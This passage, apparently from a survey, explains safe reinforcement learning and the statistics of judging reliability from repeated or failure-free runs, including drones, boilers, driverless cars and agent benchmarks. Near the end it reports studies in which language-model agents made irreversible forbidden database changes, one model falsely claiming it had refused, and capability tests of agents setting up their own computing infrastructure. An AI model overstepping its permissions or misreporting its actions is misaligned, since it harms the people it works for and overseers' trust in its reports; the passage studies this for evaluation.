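The guarantee on performance is weaker. It compares the drone only with policies that it could reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so the drone won't find a better policy on the far side of a risky region. Learning may also take a long time. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on the number of measurements is about 2.2 million for a common type of Gaussian process, a tolerance of 0.1 and the drone's six-dimensional state. Under the same assumptions, and again ignoring constants, no algorithm can guarantee success in the worst case with fewer than about 1,200 measurements.

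Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone that had to follow a heart-shaped path inside a box. Its safe set consisted of states with little or no velocity, so every plan ended with the drone nearly at a standstill. One rival controller did not learn, and another explored for its first 500 steps before starting the task. Over 10 seeds, SageDynX's total deviation from the flight of a drone with perfect knowledge was roughly a tenth of its rivals', and the experimenters saw no violations. They got similar results with a simulated racing car.

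The program that flew the drone had weaker safeguards than the one in the theorem. A computer can't check a plan against infinitely many functions, so the program checked plans against 15 random samples from the model. The theory requires an extra safety margin to make up for this, but the experimenters left it out and instead chose the number of samples so that the constraints held.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how many samples would be enough when an algorithm draws them before it has any data. With six dimensions, B = 2 and a 95% guarantee, the formula requires at least about 490,000 samples. They describe this as a conservative worst case and find that far fewer are enough in practice.

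The simulated drone also started with measurements from a grid across the whole range of allowed states and controls. The grid had two values for each of eight dimensions, or 256 points. These measurements are easy to get in a simulator, but a real drone would presumably need earlier flights in all those conditions.

### Falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy instead of a safe set. Its algorithm, SOOPER, uses a cautious policy trained on old records or in a simulator as a backup. Whenever the new policy proposes an action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the backup policy. If the total is below a budget d, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

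The new policy trains in a learned model of the environment. A training run ends when the backup policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup would have collected from there. So it learns to avoid triggering the backup whenever it can do better on its own. An extra reward for visiting uncertain situations helps it find more behaviour that passes the safety check.

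Unlike SageDynX, SOOPER learns in episodes, with a reset after each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the *expected* discounted cost stays within d in every episode. This is a looser promise than that of SageDynX. Suppose a crash costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and d is 0.01. Without discounting, each episode may have a 1% chance of a crash, so the owner should be prepared for one crash in 100 episodes. Discounting makes the promise looser still. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a crash that is certain to happen at step 500 has a cost of only about 0.007, which is within the budget. (In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues measured costs without discounting.)

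The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each, using a backup policy from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks and did at least as well as any of three rival methods that also stayed within it. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled racing car, which had to get past three tyres to a goal while making 60 decisions a second. Over five seeds, the reward rose to roughly twice that of the backup policy, and the car met the safety constraint throughout training.

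For these experiments they replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement as the error bar. This worked well, but the theorem applies only if those error bars contain the true values. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. So do Vignola and colleagues, whose method also needs someone to reset the system.

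An owner can also limit how much the agent changes after deployment. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) use old records to train a policy that aims for whatever total reward it is given as a target. After deployment, their method keeps the policy fixed and cautiously adjusts only a few such targets, using a Gaussian process to predict the results each will actually produce. They prove that this is safe with high probability and finds nearly the best targets. Even the best targets may not produce the best policy, because the old records limit what the policy can do.

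### Learning the way back

An agent without a safe policy might try to learn one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together, one to do the task and the other to return to the start. Before the task policy takes each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could get back afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. A person resets the system only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

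They tested this on five simulated tasks with five seeds each, and compared it with the usual practice of resetting after every episode. In a puck-pushing task, their agent eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up with a higher reward. An agent without any resets, learned or manual, failed to learn to catch a ball in a cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the agent kept it there and got no more practice.

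Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The cheetah, for example, has to fall off a cliff before it can learn to avoid one. Falling is acceptable in training but not in a run that a fall would end. A low number of manual resets also does not always mean few falls, because an agent that makes more attempts to get back before calling for help will be reset less often, even if it spends the extra time at the bottom of the cliff.

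*You Only Live Once*, the 2022 paper on single-life reinforcement learning, gives the agent only one attempt. Its workshop version uses the example of a robot on another planet that must reach a crater once, using experience from Earth. The paper's algorithm, QWALE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in the earlier data from those the agent is visiting now, giving more weight to earlier states that were expected to lead to high reward. The agent earns a bonus for states that resemble the earlier ones, so when it gets lost it heads back towards familiar states with high expected reward.

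The experimenters changed something in each of four simulated tasks. The agent had to move a mug from a new position, cross a plane in a strong wind, run over unfamiliar hurdles, or close both a microwave and a cabinet after earlier experience of closing only one at a time. It had 200,000 steps to finish. The table shows how many of 10 runs succeeded.

| Method | Mug | Wind | Hurdles | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
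| QWALE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Imitating earlier states | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Imitating earlier states and actions | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Ordinary further training | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Further training with a bonus for novelty | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

QWALE succeeded in 35 of 40 runs, compared with 19 for ordinary further training. "Single-life" here means that nobody resets the agent. But the problem's definition excludes traps, so the agent can't die and can recover from any mistake, and a robot that might fall into the crater needs a different method.

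*Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) speeds up this kind of recovery by having the robot choose among behaviours it has already learned, such as walking or limping. Each behaviour comes with an estimate of how much reward it would earn from the current state. These estimates are often too high in unfamiliar states, so extra training lowers a behaviour's estimate in states that came up mostly under other behaviours. At every step, the robot picks a behaviour at random, favouring those with higher estimates. In simulation, it finished more than twice as fast on average as with existing methods. A real four-legged robot pulled heavy luggage and slid along with roller skates on its front feet, though it had done neither in training.

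Other researchers have since applied reset-free learning to real robots. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) notes that many of their methods learn to reset the environment alongside the task, as Leave no Trace does. The main change in SageDynX is that it calculates whether it can get back before it tries something new, whereas Leave no Trace had to learn this from failed attempts.

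### Many runs of a single-run method

Researchers judge even these single-run methods by averaging many runs. In the wind task, QWALE took 61,000 steps on average, but its median was 1,700. The two failed runs, which counted as 200,000 steps each, account for 40,000 steps of that average. Someone with only one run would probably see the robot succeed quickly, but there is some chance it would never reach the goal.

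Averages can hide violations too. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues estimate costs from batches of 128 trajectories, so a policy can pass even if some of its trajectories exceed the budget. Eysenbach and colleagues report medians over only the seeds that solved the task, although in most experiments every seed did.

A bigger gap is that all 10 simulated drones had the same true dynamics and the same starting safe set, so the seeds didn't vary what the designer knew. Their clean record is evidence that SageDynX works when someone has described the drone and its safe states correctly. It doesn't show how often an engineer with a new drone would get that description wrong, which matters to the owner as much as δ does. To measure that, researchers would need to test many different drones in different places, each with a safe set chosen without seeing the results.

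The experimenters could also use what they knew about the simulated drone to choose a suitable number of sampled models. An engineer with only one run would lack that information and would have to get the number right before the flight.

### When the starting point or the error bounds are wrong

Vignola and colleagues tested a version of their method without error bars, which checked the safety constraint against only the model's average prediction. This version broke the constraint in both simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. In tests on a real racing car, over three seeds, the car lost more energy in collisions during training with this version than with the full method.

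Error bars that are too narrow can cause the same trouble. If the slope on Mars can really change by 4 degrees per metre instead of 2, a place 3 metres from a spot with a 6-degree margin may be 6 degrees too steep for the rover. The proof of safety adds places step by step, each relying on earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to more. The rover's readings can show that L is too small, if two nearby places differ by more than L allows, but not that L is large enough, because unvisited ground may be rougher. The bound B in SageDynX has the same weakness.

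These methods also assume that what they are learning about doesn't change. Murali and colleagues' algorithm combines each new interval with all the earlier ones, keeping only the values that lie in every interval, so that the safe set never shrinks. This is sensible on solid rock, but if the ground softens after the rover has measured it, the old lower bound stays in force. The new interval may not overlap with the old ones, which would be a useful warning that the ground has changed, but the algorithm as written has no step for handling this case.

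The backup itself may be less safe than the designer thinks. The simulated drone can always retreat to a near standstill in the air, but its model leaves out battery charge, and a real drone can hover only until its battery runs out. SOOPER requires the backup policy's expected cost to be no higher than the optimal policy's from every state, including states the backup would never have entered on its own. The backup therefore faces the same difficulty as a mentor who takes over halfway.

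A designer who is unsure of the bounds can widen them, but then the agent learns less. With L = 6, a margin of 6 degrees covers only 1 metre. If the rover's map uses 2-metre squares and the margin is about the same everywhere, the rover will never leave its starting area.

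## What repeated simulated runs measure

An engineer with a safe starting point still has to choose a learning algorithm and its settings, usually by running each candidate many times in a simulator. In the standard experiment, each run uses a different random seed. The experimenter plots a *learning curve* for each run, which shows how performance changes as the agent learns, and reduces each curve to one score, such as the average reward over the run. Experimenters usually publish the mean score across runs with a 95% confidence interval.

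Patterson and colleagues train one agent in a simple maze, and it learns a nearly optimal route. But when they train 30 agents with the same algorithm, the best and the worst perform very differently. Agents can differ because their neural networks start with different random weights, and because each agent's early choices affect the data it learns from later. A single run can't show whether the algorithm is good or the agent was lucky, so researchers don't accept it as evidence about the algorithm.

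### From the average to the next run

Suppose 30 runs have a mean score of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

80 ± 2.045 · 20/√30 ≈ 80 ± 7.5,

where 2.045 is the standard multiplier for 30 runs. This interval describes how well the engineers know the algorithm's true average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for one further run is

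80 ± 2.045 · 20 · √(1 + 1/30) ≈ 80 ± 42.

The 1/30 under the root comes from uncertainty about the mean, and the 1 comes from differences between runs, which more testing cannot remove. After 1,000 runs with the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the mean would shrink to ±1.2, but the interval for a single run would shrink only to ±39. If an engineer used the ±7.5 interval to forecast the live run, the result would fall outside it about seven times in ten.

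Many experiments use far fewer than 30 runs. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) follows the common practice of plotting means over five seeds with 95% intervals. With five runs and the same standard deviation, the 95% interval would be about ±25 for the mean and ±61 for the next run.

The normal distribution may also be a poor fit. The interval for the next run goes up to 122, which is impossible if the maximum score is 100. A simpler rule doesn't assume a normal distribution. Each of the 31 runs, counting the next one, is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next run is worse than all 30 before it is at most 1/31, or about 3%. For n earlier runs, the chance is at most 1/(n + 1).

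*Conformal Prediction* (2020) gives the general version, in which the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This requires only that the runs be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Runs with independent seeds in one simulator are exchangeable, but a run in the real plant may not be exchangeable with them. When the runs are exchangeable, the next one falls below the k-th worst of n earlier runs with probability at most k/(n + 1). An owner who wants a lower bound that the next run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below therefore needs 999 earlier runs.

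The rule does not limit how much worse the next run could be. Its probability also covers all n + 1 runs together, as *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) specifies. Once the engineers have their 30 results, the chance that the next run is worse than all of them may be well above 3%, because those results may have been unusually good. If ties are impossible, this chance is above 9.5% for about one batch in 20.

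A *tolerance interval* allows for such luck, and Patterson and colleagues recommend it to anyone who cares about individual agents. It covers a chosen share of all the agents an algorithm could produce, with a chosen level of confidence. With 46 runs, for example, the range from the lowest score to the highest covers at least 90% of agents with 95% confidence. More runs make the interval more accurate, but it does not shrink to zero width as a confidence interval does.

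### Bad runs that a small batch misses

Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's runs on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, end very badly. Ten runs include none of these about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and the experimenter then overestimates the average and underestimates the spread. In their example of such a batch, four of the confidence intervals they tried were too optimistic and missed the true mean. A more cautious type of interval contained it, but was so wide that they needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm. They found that 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately, although a batch of 30 would still contain no bad run about 21% of the time.

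DQN had rare, severe failures in nearly every environment tested. Some agents in a simulated moon lander flew off into space. In a task with a cliff, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. An agent like that has learned the wrong thing, so more episodes may not help it.

Some common ways of summarizing results hide the agents that do badly. One is to drop the best and worst quarters of the scores and average the rest. This method was originally meant for combining scores from games of very different difficulty, and it makes sense there. But it discards the worst runs, which matter most to an owner with only one agent.

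Some simulated experiments also cut episodes short. In the original version of the underpowered-car task, agents often drove around for a few thousand steps before they first got out of the valley. A later version moves the car back to the start after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and found that short cutoffs made it look better and more consistent. They compare a cutoff to picking up a robot that is stuck in a corner. Runs with cutoffs therefore include hidden resets that the live agent won't get.

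### Measuring spread and the worst runs

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose measures that keep the bad runs in view. For spread they use the *interquartile range* (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For bad outcomes they use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average of the worst part of a distribution:

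CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ the α-quantile of X].

With α = 0.05, this is the average score of the worst 5% of runs.

Suppose one algorithm's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 20. A second algorithm scores 84 in 19 runs out of 20 and zero in the other, which gives almost the same mean and a standard deviation of about 18. The second looks perfectly consistent when measured by IQR, which is zero, compared with 27 for the first. Its CVaR at 5% is also zero, compared with about 39 for the first, because the failed runs make up its worst 5%.

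Chan and colleagues apply both kinds of measure to three sets of results:

| What they compare | Spread | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moments within one training run | IQR of the changes between evaluations | CVaR of those changes, and of drawdown |
| Separate training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR of final performance |
| Repeated trials of a frozen policy | IQR across trials | CVaR across trials |

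*Drawdown* is the fall from the best performance so far. A heating controller that scores 90 in March and 60 in May has a drawdown of 30, even if its score fell only a little each day. An owner whose agent will learn in the plant needs the first two rows of the table, and an owner who freezes the agent before deploying it needs the third.

"Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" evaluates five algorithms on simulated robot bodies, with 30 training runs for each algorithm and task, and four versions of DQN on 60 Atari games, with five runs for each version and game. The algorithms with the best median scores were often not the most reliable. On the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had similar medians, the highest of the five, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. Once their learned policies were frozen, both were relatively unreliable. On Atari, Rainbow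 had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

These measures need many runs. The worst 5% of 30 runs is one or two runs, and with five runs it is just the worst one. Chan and colleagues also combine their results by ranking the algorithms on each task. The rankings help someone choose between algorithms but don't give the chance of a large loss.

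### Repeated runs of AI agents

Language models that use tools also vary from run to run, even though their weights stay fixed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where an agent's fix must pass automated tests. They combined three models with two *scaffolds* (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) and two settings for randomness. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total.

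A configuration's best and worst single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the problems, depending on the run. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change a word. It also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an owner may not be able to make an agent predictable without a larger drop in its score than they would accept.

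Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one pair with the setting at zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched more widely and solved the problem.

Each score is an average over 500 problems, so it can vary by only a few percentage points between runs even though single attempts are much less predictable. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on average. With five attempts at each problem, it would solve 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. On the other 37.4%, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A stable overall score is therefore little help in predicting whether the agent will fix a particular problem on the first try.

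Bjarnason and colleagues focus mostly on comparing agents. At the typical level of variation they found, an experimenter needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement.

Robot tasks show a similar pattern. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model control simulated robots in 54 task variants, with 50 attempts at each. The average score, with partial credit, was 34.59 out of 100. They drew smaller samples from these attempts 10,000 times to see how much the score would vary. With six attempts per variant, the middle 95% of scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six recorded attempts per variant scored 36.55.

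This range shrinks to zero at 50 attempts only because a sample of 50 includes every attempt they made. Judging by the range's width at six attempts, results from a new set of 50 per variant would still vary by about ±1.5 points. In their main comparison, the model received no depth measurements and scored 31.39 with six attempts per task, ahead of a published result of 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra with different control software. With six attempts per task, the 2.4-point gap is too small to show which system is better.

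### Choosing settings without spare lifetimes

Experimenters also use repeated runs to choose an algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate and how often it explores. They try many combinations and keep the one with the best average score, which biases that average upward. Suppose 100 combinations all have a true average of 80, and the experimenters test each with ten runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. The best of the 100 averages will be about 96 by chance alone.

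Patterson and colleagues recommend testing the winning settings again on fresh seeds. They warn that this may underestimate the algorithm's performance with its best settings, because the first stage may have picked the wrong ones. That hardly matters to an owner, who will run the chosen settings and needs to know how they perform.

The bigger difficulty is that engineers can't carry out the first stage on a live plant, because they can't go back and try a different learning rate from the same point. Patterson and colleagues call how to choose settings for deployment an open question. Engineers can use the software's defaults, tune on related simulated tasks, or build a simulator from the plant's own data. Each option relies on good settings carrying over to the live plant.

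Settings tuned for one task sometimes fail on another. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), settings tuned for perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking but failed at parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, more stored experience and longer training. Castro notes that performance often depends more on settings than on an algorithm's mathematical properties. For example, researchers reported that a new method beat Rainbow at learning Atari games from little data, but others then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

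*Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2025) compares tuning an algorithm's settings over whole lifetimes with the paper's alternative, tuning them on only the first 1% or 20% of a run. With lifetime tuning, ordinary algorithms did as well as ones designed for lifelong learning. With the shorter tuning period, the ordinary algorithms learned quickly at first and then got worse, and the lifelong learners overtook them.

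Tuning an agent on a short test favours settings that learn fast early. Mesbahi and colleagues found that it led to high learning rates and little exploration, which hurt the agent later. In one task, the learning rate chosen for DQN was ten times the default. In another, the agent explored on 1% of steps, compared with 10% when they tuned it on a whole lifetime. They got more robust settings by picking the combination with the best result on its worst seed. Someone who gets only one run might prefer that rule anyway.

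Several techniques for keeping a network able to learn reduced the later decline, but none worked in every task. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network, consistently did well in a pole-balancing task. In a world whose rules switched during the run, it did worse than the other techniques and at times worse than plain DQN. Pulling the network's weights back towards their starting values worked best in that world, but it made SAC worse at controlling a four-legged robot that had to switch from walking to running. A designer who sees only the first 1% of a run may not know which kind of task lies ahead.

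Long computing times can force similar shortcuts in a simulator. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) aimed for 50 tuning trials for each of eight algorithms, but one full run in its larger environment took almost a day, so it tuned them on only the first two tasks in each sequence.

Tuning on 1% of a lifetime still requires many fresh starts. Mesbahi and colleagues list values for DQN's settings that make 960 combinations, and they used ten seeds for each combination they tested. Running all 960 with ten seeds each, for 1% of a lifetime per run, would take as much experience as 96 lifetimes. If a heating plant runs for ten years, 1% is about five weeks. Its engineers could test only one combination at a time. Each test would run in different weather and start with the tanks as the previous test left them, and a bad combination could crack the boiler.

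## What a record without failures proves

Suppose the engineers settle on an algorithm and its settings, run it 30 more times in the simulator, and the boiler never cracks. This is a *failure-free record*, a series of trials in which the failure of interest never occurred. It is good news, but they would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing 30 clean runs even if the algorithm cracked the boiler in one run in 100 on average.

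### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If p is the same every time and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To rule out a failure probability p of 1% at 95% confidence, the engineers need enough trials that a controller with p = 1% would pass them all at most 5% of the time. The number of trials n must therefore satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so they need 299 clean trials. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log 0.05 is close to −3, so the required number is about 3/p. Equivalently, n clean trials rule out failure probabilities above about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. The exact limit for the engineers' 30 runs is 9.5%.

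An agent that will be used many times needs far more testing. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 uses below 1%, the chance of failure per use, p, must be no more than about one in a million, and it takes about three million clean trials to show that. The same 1% limit requires about 300 clean trials per planned use, regardless of the number of uses.

The 95% describes the test procedure and is not the probability that this controller is safe. Before testing starts, the chance that a controller will pass 299 tests and then fail its one live run is p(1 − p)²⁹⁹. This is at most 0.12% for any p, which is tighter than the 1 in 300 from the ranking rule for exchangeable runs. But both bounds cover the tests and the live run together. They don't limit the chance that a controller that has already passed will fail its live run, which is what its owner wants to know.

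### What the prior contributes

A Bayesian calculation answers the owner's question directly, but it needs a prior for p. With a uniform prior, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance that the next trial fails after n clean ones is

1/(n + 2).

After 299 clean trials, the chance that the next trial fails is 1 in 301. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so a controller with 299 clean trials has only an even chance of getting through another 300 without a failure. An owner who wants a 99% chance of 10,000 clean uses needs about 990,000 clean trials first, a third of the earlier figure.

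A uniform prior is an odd choice for a controller that competent people designed, since it makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below. Other priors can give very different answers. Suppose two engineers are each 50% sure that the controller can never crack the boiler. If it can, the first thinks all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely, while the second thinks p is 1 in 10,000. After 299 clean trials, the first puts the chance of a crack in 10,000 uses at 0.3%, and the second puts it at 31%. The trials nearly rule out the high failure rates that worried the first engineer, but a controller with p = 1 in 10,000 would pass all 299 trials 97% of the time.

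### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

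In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system meant to have only a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

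Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program's failure rate as its programmers removed bugs. According to the trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In Littlewood and Strigini's real data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364.

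They also show that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. An engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore believe before the test that the median is close to a million. They find that a good development method usually can't justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the formula above still gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail on the next.

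### Conservative Bayesian inference

If so much depends on the prior, an assessor should claim only as much prior knowledge as they can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) develop a method for this, *conservative Bayesian inference*, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor makes a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one with the least favourable conclusion.

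Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most b, a looser bound than ε. After a clean record, the worst prior puts all the confidence θ exactly at ε and all the doubt just above b. There the claim is false, but only barely, so a clean record does the least to rule it out. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

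Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. In a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the rule of three to calculate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

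Strong prior confidence can make it harder to show that a car is safe if the car has accidents. The RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, and Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths in that distance. If 43 deaths occur, the assessor who began with 90% confidence needs 79 billion miles instead. That many deaths would be very surprising if the car were 100 times safer than a human, so the assessor gives much more weight to the initial doubts.

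The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose an owner was 90% sure before testing that a controller could never fail, and then saw 299 clean trials. For the next trial, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate of about 1 in 290, which makes the chance of failure about 0.013%. For the next 10,000 trials, it puts that 10% on a rate of about 1 in 2,700, which makes the chance of at least one failure 8.8%, barely below the owner's initial 10% doubt. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives an answer that is too optimistic.

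### Driverless mileage so far

In September 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with about 3 instead of the roughly 58 expected at the human rate. This is strong evidence, because human drivers have such crashes often enough for a large drop to be obvious.

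Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths alone. Its mileage almost equals the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation requires miles without a death, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. The RAND benchmark is also a national figure, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the kinds of city streets it serves, excluding freeways.

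Three of the five cities had no serious crashes. The table applies the rule of three to each of these and gives the rates per million miles.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest rate not ruled out | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's serious-crash rate in Atlanta could therefore still be higher than the human rate, despite its perfect record there. It is reasonable to expect its cars to do about as well in Atlanta as in the other cities, but only because of their records in those cities.

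A fleet operator can build up such evidence gradually through "confidence bootstrapping", deploying cautiously at first and expanding as safe operation accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on this approach and finds that even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the logs record that a car's safety monitor made an error but not whether it missed a hazard or braked unnecessarily.

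### AI agents that fail some of the time

Testers of AI agents often have far fewer trials than this. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine language models 20 office tasks in simulated customer-service and IT departments, for 2,128 runs in all. Each run started with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program compared the copy with the original and counted any irreversible change outside the scope of the task as damage. One task required the agent to wait for a board's approval before making a change, and models from all six families tested did damage on that task in at least some of their runs.

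Even the worst combination of model and task did damage in only 12 of 16 runs, so a single test often misses the problem. Across 13 combinations that sometimes did damage, a single run was clean 80% of the time on average. For models that Khurdi had held back to confirm the result, the figure was 57.5%, but it came from only five combinations, below the minimum of eight Khurdi had set in advance.

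The most capable model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and four runs in a row would show none slightly more than half the time. A tester would need 18 runs to bring the chance of a clean record below 5%.

Khurdi's title is a claim about failures that never appeared, so the same limits apply to it. None of the five held-back combinations failed every time, but the share of such combinations that do could still be as high as 45%. (The rule of three gives 60%, but it is a poor approximation for so few trials.) Khurdi also designed the tasks so that models would do damage on some runs and not others. The study is good evidence that one clean run can mean little, but it can't show how common such unpredictable damage is in ordinary office work.

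A record can also show no failures because the check missed them. In 12 of 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but stated that it had refused, so a tester who read only the transcripts would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The test environment's checks covered only a few database fields and counted 21 of 58 damaging runs as successes. More runs wouldn't have helped, because these checks couldn't detect damage elsewhere in the database.

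### One clean record, many attempts

Some safety tests ask whether an agent is *able* to do something dangerous, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. In these tests, a clean record is one in which every attempt fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what such a record implies about a deployment in which the agent can keep trying.

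Some evaluations use tasks with several milestones that the agent must pass in order. Testers place the agent at the start of each milestone and let it try a few times. In one published evaluation, two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If the chance of success is the same at every milestone, each model's 40 failures rule out a chance above about 8.8% per attempt, at 97.5% confidence.

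What this means for deployment depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance that it finishes within B attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, is at most (B − 3)p⁴. If it keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. With p = 8.8%, the risks are:

| Attempts | Every failure erases all progress | Failures erase nothing |
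|---|---|---|
| 10 | at most 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 100 | at most 0.6% | 98% |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also allow the chance of success to differ between milestones. They prove that the 40 failures are enough to keep the risk below 1% for 169 attempts if each failure erases all the agent's progress, as when an intruder has to start again after each alarm. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, like an intruder who keeps every password found so far, the limit is 10 attempts.

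The proofs assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. This assumption can fail if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent has access to a tool that makes every step easy, and that without it the agent always fails. Testing two milestones separately, each in a fresh setting, would show a 1% chance of passing each and suggest a 0.01% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%. The assumption also fails if the agent improves from one attempt to the next, and the tests cannot detect either problem.

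### Forecasting behaviour that has not appeared

A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how close each trial came to failing. Testers of a language model can recover some of this information by measuring the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the prompt didn't produce it when they tried it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict what will happen over many more prompts than they test.

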